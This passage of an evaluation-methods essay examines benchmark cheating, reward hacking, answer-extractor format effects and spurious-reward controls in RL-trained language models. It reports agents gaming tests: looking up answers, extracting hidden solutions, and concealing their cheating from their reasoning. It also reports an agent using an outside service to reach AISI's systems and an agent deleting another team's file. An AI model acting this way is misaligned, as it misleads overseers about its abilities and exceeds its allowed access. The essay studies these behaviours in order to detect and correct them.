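Some agents find the answer somewhere the evaluator forgot to block, such as in leftover grading data or on a web page. Others change the program that measures their work, make up the results of steps they skipped, or write code that handles only the cases they expect in the tests. In guidance from late 2025, the US standards agency NIST gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in software projects. Users of the benchmark discovered that agents were looking up later versions of the code in the project's history. NIST also reports that models' performance fell by about 15 percent when the company Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks.

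NIST counts a solution as cheating if it goes against the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the prompt forbade it or what the model understood. This definition is useful for judging whether a score measures the intended ability. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with real work would also want to know if it broke an explicit rule. Cheating also distorts comparisons between models, because models that cheat gain an advantage over those that do the intended task.

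### The same runs, three time horizons

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had to decide how to score cheating in June of that year, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures models by their 50% time horizon. It times people on a set of software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success at each human completion time $t$:

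$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \log t)}}$$

The horizon is the human time at which this chance is one half, $t = e^{a/b}$. A model with a horizon of 11 hours succeeds on about half of tasks that take a person 11 hours, however long the model itself runs. The curve assumes difficulty for the model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found this roughly true except for tasks that take a person between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises.

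METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs.

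| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Without cheating, the model would have failed |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Cheating is unrelated to whether the model could have solved the task |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range | Cheating is as good as solving the task |

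The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons doubled every four months in METR's earlier results. At that pace, a 24-fold increase would take about a year and a half.

A model's measured success rate depends on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solves it without cheating three times, fails without cheating three times, and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if the evaluator excludes the runs with cheating, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success.

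Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model did the intended task. It underestimates ability if the model took shortcuts on tasks it could have solved. It can also overestimate ability, because any cheating that the evaluator missed still counts as success. Dropping runs with cheating overestimates ability if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, because this removes attempts that would have failed and keeps the successes. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model gets points, which is a real skill but not the one the tasks are meant to test.

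METR also had little data on long tasks, which mattered most for these estimates. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, as The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out. Dropping the cheating runs left no data for several of the informative long tasks, which is why that interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve the post, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. METR's update in November 2026 added much longer tasks, which should help with the shortage of data but does not settle which rule to use.

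### What an audit of transcripts can recover

An experiment at the security company Dreadnode gives some idea of which rule comes closest. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models from seven developers 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of security challenges. In each task, the agent has to break into a system or decode something to find a hidden string, and it passes by submitting the right string. The agents could search the web. Each model attempted every task under three sets of instructions, producing 1,518 transcripts. The analysis covers 1,495 of them, because one model mostly stopped without acting under one set of instructions.

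A language model checked each transcript for cheating. It tended to miss cheating deep inside transcripts of more than 100 messages, so a simple program also searched for actions that suggested cheating, such as a web search for the name of the competition a task came from. The language model then rechecked the transcripts where their results differed, and a person decided the cases that were still unresolved.

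| | No instruction about cheating | Instruction not to cheat | Warning that cheating means automatic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Average rate of honest solutions | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Attempts that involved cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 of 210 | 30 of 204 | 11 of 185 |

When the prompt didn't tell the models not to cheat, more than a third of their passes involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Their rate of honest solutions was 26.1 percent, but it rose by eight to ten points when the prompt told them not to cheat, so they could do more than the first rate suggested. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks without the instruction, 8 of them honestly, and 20 with a plain instruction, all of them honestly. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 went from 2 honest solutions to 9. Kouremetis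 and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's score without the instruction as inflated fivefold, which is true of those runs but makes the model's ability look much lower than it was.

Their marking also contributes to the gap. They treat a web search for a specific challenge as cheating even without evidence that the agent found a solution, so some "cheated" passes may contain honest work. Under the strict warning, when little cheating remained, the models solved about 35 percent of the tasks. In the runs without instructions, counting cheating as failure gives 26 percent, dropping every run with cheating gives 39 percent, and counting cheated passes as successes gives 41.5 percent. Counting cheating as failure was therefore the furthest from the 35 percent solved under the strict warning. That may not be true of METR's long tasks, which a model may have been unable to solve honestly.

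Each model tried each task only once per set of instructions. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that a model's total could change by about four tasks out of 23 by chance, so the averages are more reliable than most of the differences between individual models. The instructions also didn't stop every kind of cheating. Cheating through web search fell from 161 attempts with no instruction to 25 with the strict warning, but searching the test environment for the answer rose from 15 to 20. Eight models still passed at least one task by cheating.

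To check a reported gain, the evaluator has to audit both the base model and the trained model for cheating. Suppose the base model passes 30 of 100 tasks, 2 of them by cheating, and the trained model passes 45, 15 of them by cheating. The reported gain is 15 points, but it falls to 2 if cheated passes count as failures. If the trained model could have solved 8 of its 15 cheated tasks honestly, and the base model neither of its 2, the real gain is 10 points. The evaluator can find out by closing the shortcut and running both models again on those tasks.

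### Tasks with no honest solution

An audit depends on someone's judgement of each transcript. Evaluators can avoid much of this judgement by making a task impossible, for instance by writing tests that contradict the instructions, so that any pass is a cheat. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common coding benchmarks, and NIST reports that some leading models cheated on most of them. Here too, stricter instructions reduced cheating. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, they cut the cheating rate from over 85 percent to as low as 1 percent.

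The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once ran such a test by accident. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a security task that a configuration error had made unsolvable. The model kept looking for a solution and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

A cheating rate on impossible tasks is useful for comparing the trained model with its base model. If the trained model cheats far more often, its passes on the real benchmark need a closer audit. The rate cannot be subtracted from an ordinary benchmark score, because it measures how often a model cheats when it has no honest way to pass, and most benchmark tasks can be passed honestly.

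Another design keeps the task solvable but plants a shortcut whose use a program can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this with a well-known set of command-line tasks, so no person or language model has to decide whether an agent cheated. The agent can choose between honest work and the shortcut, which is closer to a normal test. However, the method catches only planted shortcuts, and an agent may find others.

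### Stronger tests for work that has already passed

Weak tests can also let ordinary mistakes through, as they did in Zhang's training experiment. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how much room SWE-bench Verified leaves for wrong answers to pass.

For 49 of the benchmark's tasks, Rajan asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to write fixes that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing fix and the benchmark's reference fix on the same inputs and compared the results. On 11 tasks (22.4 percent), the tests accepted a fix that behaved differently from the reference. An earlier version of the paper reported 28.6 percent, but that figure included three tasks where the supposedly wrong fixes were identical to the reference fix or differed from it only trivially.

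The rate depends on the attacking model. When the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the fixes, 57.8 percent of tasks, averaged over three runs, accepted a fix that behaved differently from the reference fix. Both attacking models saw part of the reference fix, and without it the newer model's rate was 32.0 percent. A fix that behaves differently isn't always wrong, since a bug can have several valid fixes. The two main rates drop to 8.2 and 21.8 percent when counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes.

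These figures show what the tests would let through, but models may seldom exploit it. Across 134 published sets of results, models' pass rates were 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Rajan traced most of this gap to the exploitable tasks being easier to pass by any means, rather than to widespread exploitation.

A more direct check is to write new tests for the answers that models submitted. *TestJack* (2026) does this for each passing run, targeting requirements that the answer may have missed, and keeps a new test only if the reference solution passes it. According to Rajan, it rejected 34.4 percent of 4,487 passing runs on five coding benchmarks, including 43.5 percent of those on DeepSWE. Rajan checked 1,344 passing answers on DeepSWE and confirmed only 12 (0.9 percent) as wrong.

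The two audits covered different models and runs, but much of this disagreement may come from how much proof each required. In Rajan's audit, 542 answers, or 40 percent, behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the task. Two language models agreed that 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter review by a language model confirmed 12. Counting every such difference as an error would have given a figure close to *TestJack*'s. No person labelled the cases, so the number of wrong passes on DeepSWE remains unclear.

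New tests need checking as well. In Rajan's experiments, 61.9 percent of the tests that a language model wrote to block wrong fixes also rejected the reference fix. An evaluator should run each new test on a known correct solution and on the wrong answer it is meant to catch. The evaluator should then regrade the base and trained models' answers with the same tests.

### A model and its RL-trained sibling

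*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) offers suggestive comparative evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to cheat on tests. The benchmark gives agents realistic jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs, each with an honest solution and some shortcuts. A grader outside the agent's workspace checks whether the result is correct, and a separate set of rules checks the logs for exploits, so a run can be correct and still count as cheating.

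Among 13 models, the share of tasks a model exploited ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent. Two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share their architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mostly on example responses, and trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. V3 exploited 0.6 percent of its tasks (95 percent interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5). R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four kinds of task.

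The difference is too large to be chance, even though V3's rate rests on only one or two runs. But it does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, as Thaman acknowledges, because the two models differed in all their training after pretraining. V3's training on examples may have suppressed exploits that the base model would have used. A cleaner experiment would test the base model before and after reinforcement learning.

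R1-Zero also got more tasks right, 81.2 percent compared with 77.8, but this 3.4-point gain is much smaller than the 13.3-point rise in exploits. If every run with an exploit was also marked correct, R1-Zero's rate of honest successes was only about 67 percent, about ten points below V3's. If no run with an exploit was marked correct, the full gain stands. The two totals don't show how many runs with exploits were marked correct, so an evaluator needs to record correctness and cheating for each run and report how often both occur together.

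Thaman also closed off many shortcuts, for instance by restricting access to files and protecting the grading code. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. As in the Dreadnode experiment, models had often cheated on tasks they could solve without cheating.

### Why cheating rates vary, and what a low rate can hide

The same model can cheat at very different rates in different evaluations. The technology writer 茄子 (2026) reports in *最新安全评估报告* that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1 percent of its runs in AISI's security tests, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent. In the Dreadnode experiment, with no instruction against cheating, the figures were 56.5 and 43.5 percent. One likely reason is that AISI counted actions that were out of scope or against its rules, whereas Dreadnode's agents had no such rules in that condition.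 When Dreadnode's agents were plainly told not to cheat, the rates fell to 30.4 and 21.7 percent.

How often a model cheats also depends on opportunity and task difficulty. Kouremetis and colleagues cite earlier METR results in which frontier models cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30 percent on research engineering tasks. Thaman made tasks harder while leaving the shortcuts unchanged, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0 to 1.8 percent, and R1-Zero's from 13.9 to 22.3 percent. An evaluator who measures cheating on easy tasks may therefore underestimate it on hard ones, where a trained model's gains often appear.

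Seeing other agents cheat can also change how often an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with six frontier models in which agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the shared record of earlier submissions was empty, 33 percent of agents cheated, compared with 94 percent after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

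Current models cheat at very different rates, even on a single test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 62.8 percent, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The test covers more than false passes. In one case Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using. A high rate is a reason to audit a model's benchmark results, but it does not show by how many points they are inflated.

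A low measured rate of cheating may only mean that the search missed cases. Earlier audits of Cybench found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and in 3.4 percent of successful runs, far below the 37.1 percent of passes in the Dreadnode experiment, which defined cheating more broadly and did not warn the model against it. If a detector catches half of all cheating and raises no false alarms, a detected rate of 2 percent means a true rate of 4 percent. Asking the model does not reliably reveal the missed cases. AISI found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

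A fall in detected cheating from one model to the next is ambiguous for the same reason. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since training could have taught them to avoid detection. A low rate is more convincing when the evaluator also reports how much known cheating the detector caught. AISI checked its automated monitor against examples people had already identified, but still treats its rates as lower bounds.

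## Scoring both models the same way

A model trained with reinforcement learning can outscore its base model without giving better answers, even if it did not hack its training reward or take shortcuts on the benchmark. This can happen when the test conditions suit the trained model better. One of these conditions is the answer extractor, the program that finds the final answer in a model's text.

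### One answer, two scores

Many extractors look for the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around a result. In mathematics training, the verifier often looks there too. A correct answer outside the box then gets no reward, so training teaches the model to box its answer as well as to get it right.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how large a gain this habit can produce. One question in ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, asks for a runner's average speed. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ends its response by saying the correct answer is B, 5 m/s. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the same model writes B in a box. Both answers are right, but an extractor that reads only boxes marks the base model wrong.

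On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, this extractor puts the trained model 30.6 points ahead. Lyu then scored the same stored responses with a second extractor, which accepts either a box or a plain statement such as "the answer is B". The lead fell to 9.8 points. Let $T_1$ and $B_1$ be the scores of the trained and base models under the original extractor, and $T_2$ and $B_2$ their scores under the second one. The format gain is the part of the lead that disappears when the extractor changes:

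$$(T_1 - B_1) - (T_2 - B_2) = 30.6 - 9.8 = 20.8$$

Format therefore accounts for 20.8 points, or 68 percent of the reported gain.

Even 9.8 points is probably too high. The second extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses, compared with 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, the base model had given the right answer in a form that the extractor didn't recognise, usually by writing out the whole option on a line of its own. Those 43 responses are worth 8.6 points. Two other extractors from public code gave different results again:

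| What the extractor looks for | Trained model's gain on the same 500 questions |
|---|---|
| Only a box | +30.6 |
| A box or a stated answer (Lyu's second extractor) | +9.8 |
| A box first, then option letters in the text | +1.0 |
| A line reading "Answer:" and a letter | −1.8 |

The last extractor comes from an evaluation whose own prompt asks for such a line, which Lyu's prompts did not.

### How much of the gain was format

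Lyu did the same for other released models and their bases on ARC-Challenge and two broad knowledge tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Each comparison covered one pair of models on one benchmark, with one prompt and one extractor copied from public code. In the 46 comparisons with a clear reported gain and enough readable answers, the average gain was 22.5 points with the original extractors and 4.0 points with the second extractor. Format therefore accounted for 82 percent of the gain, with a 95 percent interval from 77 to 87.

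The base models boxed their answers less often than the trained models did. When the second extractor could read an answer, the response contained a box 26.6 percent of the time for the base models and 58.3 percent of the time for the trained models. On two sets of mathematics problems, however, both kinds of model used a box at least 96 percent of the time, and the extractors that read only boxes showed almost no format gain. Lyu can't tell whether the problem on the other tests comes from their subject matter or their multiple-choice format. It matters either way, because researchers often cite gains on such tests as evidence that training on mathematics improves reasoning in general.

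The 46 comparisons are far from independent, because they come from four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, and three Qwen pairs supply 98.5 percent of the total reported gain. Including every readable comparison whose reported gain was not zero lowers the format share to 75 percent. The format share is 79 percent when the prompt asks for a boxed answer and 86 percent when it doesn't, so the request helps the base models only a little.

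Lyu also wrote the second extractor, so its rules might have favoured one side. As a check, two language models read 2,720 of the responses without being shown the correct answers or which model had written each response, and a third settled their disagreements. By their readings, 77 percent of the gain came from format. When the extractor found a letter, the readers found the same one 98.6 percent of the time. They also found answers that the extractor had missed, and these were right more often for the trained models, which explains why their figure is lower than the extractor's 82 percent. The sample is too small to show that the two figures differ, and no person has read the responses.

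The result did not hold for a larger pair. For Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO, format made up 2.1 percent of the gain over nine comparisons, with an interval from −18.5 to 19.9. When the prompt asked for a box, this base model boxed its answer in 99.2 percent of responses, compared with 42.2 percent for the smaller base models. The pair differs from the others in size, training recipe and laboratory, so the cause is unclear. But if a base model already puts its answers where the extractor looks, better formatting can add little to its score, and a team can check this before training.

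The 82 percent figure does not show that 82 percent of published gains come from format, because Lyu generated the responses, wrote the prompts, and applied some extractors to benchmarks that the extractors' developers had not used them on. The developers of the four smaller trained models based their own evaluation on the more flexible extractor, which also reads letters in the text. Where that extractor showed a clear gain, the format share was 56 percent. Published results are still open to the same error, since 13 of 17 multiple-choice results in recent releases relied on extracting answers from text.

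Some cases are hard to classify. In a pilot with a different prompt, the format share for one pair on MMLU was only 31 percent, but the base model gave no readable answer in 45 percent of its responses. When the two models did answer, they were about equally accurate, at 55.8 and 56.7 percent. Most of the remaining gain came from answering more often, which is similar to the finishing effect Yang measured.

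### Prompts and chat templates

The prompt changes the response itself, whereas the extractor affects only how a program reads it. Developers usually wrap each question in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Models tuned for conversation have these markers throughout their training data, but a base model may not have been trained on them.

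Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested four Qwen models with and without the official template on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Model | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 72.2% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 67.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8% | 72.2% |

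The template lowers the base models' scores by 22 to 28 points and barely lowers the tuned models' scores. If a team trains and tests with it, the base model starts from the lower score, and part of the gain comes from the model getting used to the markers. Wu and colleagues think this explains much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain in their own runs.

Dropping the template for every model is also unfair. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that models tuned to follow instructions lose accuracy without a template. Identical prompts can therefore favour one model, so a fair comparison gives each model a prompt that suits it.

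Qwen2.5-Math-7B is unusually sensitive to the rest of the prompt too. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried five prompts on the untrained model in *Spurious Rewards*. It solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500 with Qwen's default prompt, 55.8 percent when a short label introduced the question as a mathematics problem, and 61.6 and 63.2 percent with prompts from two other research groups. It scored highest, 68.8 percent, when the question followed a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin-like placeholder text. Other random text didn't always help.

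Most of that last jump came from the model giving better answers, without any training, rather than from the extractor reading more of them. Accuracy rose by 19.4 points between the default prompt and the placeholder text, but the share of responses with a readable answer rose only from 78.9 to 84.1 percent. The prompt with the highest share of readable answers, 93.1 percent, ranked only third in accuracy.

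Shao and colleagues trained the model with three of these prompts, including the default, and it reached a similar accuracy each time. The size of the gain therefore depended largely on how poorly the base model scored with each prompt. With the default prompt, training on correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points to 78.5 percent. The gain is 9.7 points if measured from the 68.8 percent that the base model reached with the placeholder text. That comparison slightly favors the base model, because its prompt was the best of five on the test itself.

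### Base models that score too low

*Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) checks seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers for this problem. It compares each paper's score for the base model, before reinforcement learning, with Qwen's official figures or with measurements by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported too low a score for the base model, and in several cases the trained model did worse than the properly measured base. Likely causes included poor answer extraction, the wrong temperature (a setting for how random the sampling is) and tight token limits.

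*Spurious Rewards* was one of the seven. It reported a base score of 49.4 percent, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3 percent. If the higher figure is right, the gain from correct rewards shrinks from 29.1 points to 14.2.

But this subtraction uses scores from two different evaluations. A better set-up might also have raised the trained model's score, and we would have to rerun both models to find out by how much. Some of Qwen's official scores also came from prompts that included worked examples, which the trained models did not always get. Chandak and colleagues reply that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt. That is a reasonable demand, but the essay shows only that these papers had not established the size of their gains, not that the gains were zero.

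Hochlehnert and colleagues reran base and trained models together, with sampling settings tuned for each, and some gains remained. Three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 76.5 and 79.4 percent on MATH-500, 12 to 15 points above the base model. Those gains are too large to be due to chance, but the base model might have scored higher with a different prompt.

### Thirty questions

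Many papers report results on AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. One question is worth 3.3 points. If a model has a true accuracy $p$ and a test has $n$ questions, the standard error of its score from a single run is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091$$

for a model that is right half the time. That is about 9 points, so a 95 percent interval reaches about 18 points either way. If two such models each get one run and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points.

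This error has two parts. If $p_i$ is the model's chance of solving question $i$, and a bar means an average over questions, then

$$\frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{n} = \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n}$$

The first term on the right comes from luck in the attempts, and averaging over $K$ runs with different random seeds divides it by $K$. The second comes from luck in which questions the test contains, and more runs don't reduce it. A model that always solves the same 15 of 30 questions and never the others gets the same score on every run, but a different set of 30 questions could change that score by many points.

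Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and up to 13 on AMC 2023, a competition set with 40 questions. They recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small. Changing the temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points, and the same model's score on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters. One model scored 22.2 percent with one evaluation package and 17.7 percent with another. Low token limits reduced accuracy by cutting off answers.

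In their reruns with ten seeds, a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 averaged 28.7 percent on AIME 2024. The standard deviation between runs was 4.8 points, so the standard error of the average is 4.8 / √10, or about 1.5. Open-RS2, a version with further reinforcement learning, averaged 31.3 percent with a standard deviation of 7.7. The difference of 2.6 points is smaller than its standard error of about 2.9. The developers of Open-RS2 and its sibling models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. Another version, DeepScaleR, averaged 37.0 percent. Its lead of 8.3 points over the distilled model is more than three standard errors, and it had a similar lead of 8.0 points on AIME 2025.

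### How to rescore a reported gain

The evaluator should store every response from both models, along with the prompt, seed, sampling settings and token limit. The evaluator can then rescore the responses with a different answer extractor in seconds on an ordinary computer, without running either model again. If a team publishes its responses, outsiders can rescore them too.

Next, the evaluator should score the stored responses with a second extractor that accepts answers in more than one form. If the gain changes a lot, part of it came from how the answers were extracted. The evaluator should also report how often each extractor finds an answer for each model, because the second extractor can also favor one model. In a small test on a Llama model, Lyu found that the second extractor often failed to find the answers after training. It showed a loss of 19 points, although the two models were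 about equally accurate on the responses it could read. To catch this problem, the evaluator should read a sample of the responses from which the extractors got different answers or none. It also helps to count the responses that hit the token limit. Lyu could not score one small base model because nearly all its responses ran to the limit of 2,048 tokens.

The evaluator should then rerun the base model with other prompts, with and without the chat template, and at several temperatures, giving it as many tries as the trained model got. The settings should be chosen using separate questions, because the best of ten noisy scores on the test itself is partly luck.

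Finally, the evaluator compares the models question by question. For each of the $n$ questions, the evaluator subtracts the base model's success rate over several seeds from the trained model's. The gain is the average of these differences $d_i$, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. This is usually smaller than the standard error calculated from the two models' overall scores separately, because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, and subtraction removes that shared difficulty.

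If the base model answers 15 of 30 questions correctly and the trained model answers 18, with one run each, the gain is 10 points. Its standard error is about 13 points if the two scores are treated as independent. Comparing the models question by question reduces this error. If the trained model solved four questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved, the standard error of the paired difference is about 7 points. The gain could still be due to chance, because only five questions changed, and five tosses of a fair coin split four to one or more unevenly three times in eight. A larger test would help most. Several runs per question would also help, but they would only reduce the effect of luck in the attempts. Neither would show whether a second training run would produce the same gain. To find out, the team has to repeat the training, as Zhang did with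 five seeds in the experiment on weak tests.

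## Training a comparison model on meaningless rewards

A model's benchmark scores can improve under fair scoring for reasons that have little to do with the rewards. Some of the parameter changes made during training alter the model's habits largely regardless of which answers the verifier accepted. To test for this, a team can repeat the training run on the same base model with a reward that carries no information about correctness. The second run is a control, like the placebo group in a drug trial.

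### Rewarding noise and wrong answers

Shao and colleagues, whose prompt tests showed how much Qwen2.5-Math-7B's base score can vary, used this control in the main experiment of *Spurious Rewards*. They trained the model with GRPO on a public collection of competition problems, with 16 rollouts per prompt and no penalty for drifting from the base model, and changed only the reward between runs. The table gives the gains in percentage points over the base model's score of 49.4 percent on MATH-500.

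| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain after 150 steps | Gain after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | its answer is correct | +28.8 | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the most common of 64 answers from the base model | +27.0 | +27.1 |
| Incorrect label | it gives the base model's most common answer, on questions where that answer is wrong | +24.2 | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin flip comes up heads | +15.6 | +21.4 |
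| Format | it contains a box with something in it | +22.0 | +13.8 |

A coin flip accepts half of all wrong answers and rejects half of all correct ones, so $J$ is zero. According to the theory of Rad and colleagues, training should then cause no systematic change, and in their programming runs it caused almost none. In this experiment, coin-flip rewards raised the score by 21.4 points, nearly three quarters of the gain from true rewards. Rewarding a random 70, 30 or even 0.1 percent of responses also raised the score by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.1 percent, fewer than one group in sixty contains any reward.

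The incorrect labels carry some information, even though they look worse than noise. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the reward often goes to mostly sound reasoning. A response must also contain a readable answer to earn the reward. Wu and colleagues' study of contaminated benchmarks includes a harsher reward that accepts every wrong answer and rejects every correct one. The format reward also carries information, because it favours the box that the answer extractor looks for. Of the rewards in the table, the random one is the cleanest control because only it is independent of what the model wrote.

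The model trained with random rewards scored 70.8 percent, only two points higher than the 68.8 percent it scored before training with placeholder text in its prompt. Much of the gain from random rewards may therefore have come from making up for an unsuitable prompt.

Spurious rewards left two other models roughly where they had started or made them worse. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, started at 9.0 percent and gained about 15.5 points with true rewards, but did not benefit from the other rewards. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8 percent and gained 7.4 and 7.2 points with two rewards that carried real information about correctness. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which has had less mathematical training than the Math version, improved clearly even with incorrect labels.

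### Programs that never run

Shao and colleagues found that the Qwen model they trained on coin-flip rewards often writes a Python program as part of its solution and then writes down what the program would print, although it has no way to run code. They call this code reasoning. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a short program, gave its output as 10.816653826391969, and correctly answered $3\sqrt{13}$.

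Before training, 65.0 percent of the model's responses contained code. Those responses were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the rest. (A table in the paper gives the second figure as 35.0 percent, but only 28.0 is consistent with the overall score of 49.4 percent.) With spurious rewards, the share of responses containing code rose above 90 percent, and with random rewards it eventually reached 95.6 percent.

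This shift alone can't explain the whole gain. If the model's accuracy with code and its accuracy in words had both stayed the same, raising the share of code to 95.6 percent would have lifted the score to about 59.5 percent, accounting for 10 of the 21.4 points gained. Accuracy rose more than this calculation assumes on the problems where the model changed its method. Averaged over the rewards, 58 percent of the gain came from problems that the model first tackled in words and later with code. Another 21 percent came from problems that it tackled in words both times.

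Responses with code might be more accurate only because the model uses code on easier problems. To test whether the code itself helps, Shao and colleagues took each model without further training and made it begin its response with a sentence saying it would use Python.

| Model | Usual prompt | Forced to start with Python | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 60.4% | +24.2 |
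| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | 7.8% | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% | −21.6 |

So writing code helps the two Math models and hurts most of the others. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92.2 percent of its responses, but it was right more often when it didn't. Its gains came almost entirely from problems on which it stopped writing code.

They also trained models by rewarding any response that contained the word "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99 percent of its responses, and its score rose at least as much as with the forced opening. The same reward had ruined a smaller Qwen model in Egashira and colleagues' experiments on decimal sums. Responses containing the word tended to be worse than the others in those experiments but better in these.

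Forbidding code gave more mixed results. When the format reward required a boxed expression and no Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved. When it was trained on incorrect labels with the same ban, it gained as much as before on MATH-500 and somewhat less on harder competition problems. It also still improved under the ban with true rewards. Code reasoning therefore seems to account for the gain from format rewards, but training can also strengthen other useful habits, such as avoiding repetition. Rewarding any response that did not repeat a string more than ten times also raised the Math models' scores, but did little for the other models.

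The runs with true and random rewards also produced different models. After 150 steps of random rewards, the model used code on 410 of the 500 test problems, up from 325, and got 65.0 percent right. The model trained for 150 steps on true rewards used code on only 237 and got 78.2 percent right. Its use of code rose sharply at first, then fell as its reasoning in words improved.

### How clipping could favour likely tokens

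This model does better when it writes more code, but a random reward is equally likely to go to a response with or without code. Shao and colleagues looked to GRPO's clipping rule to explain why training on random rewards still made the model write more code.

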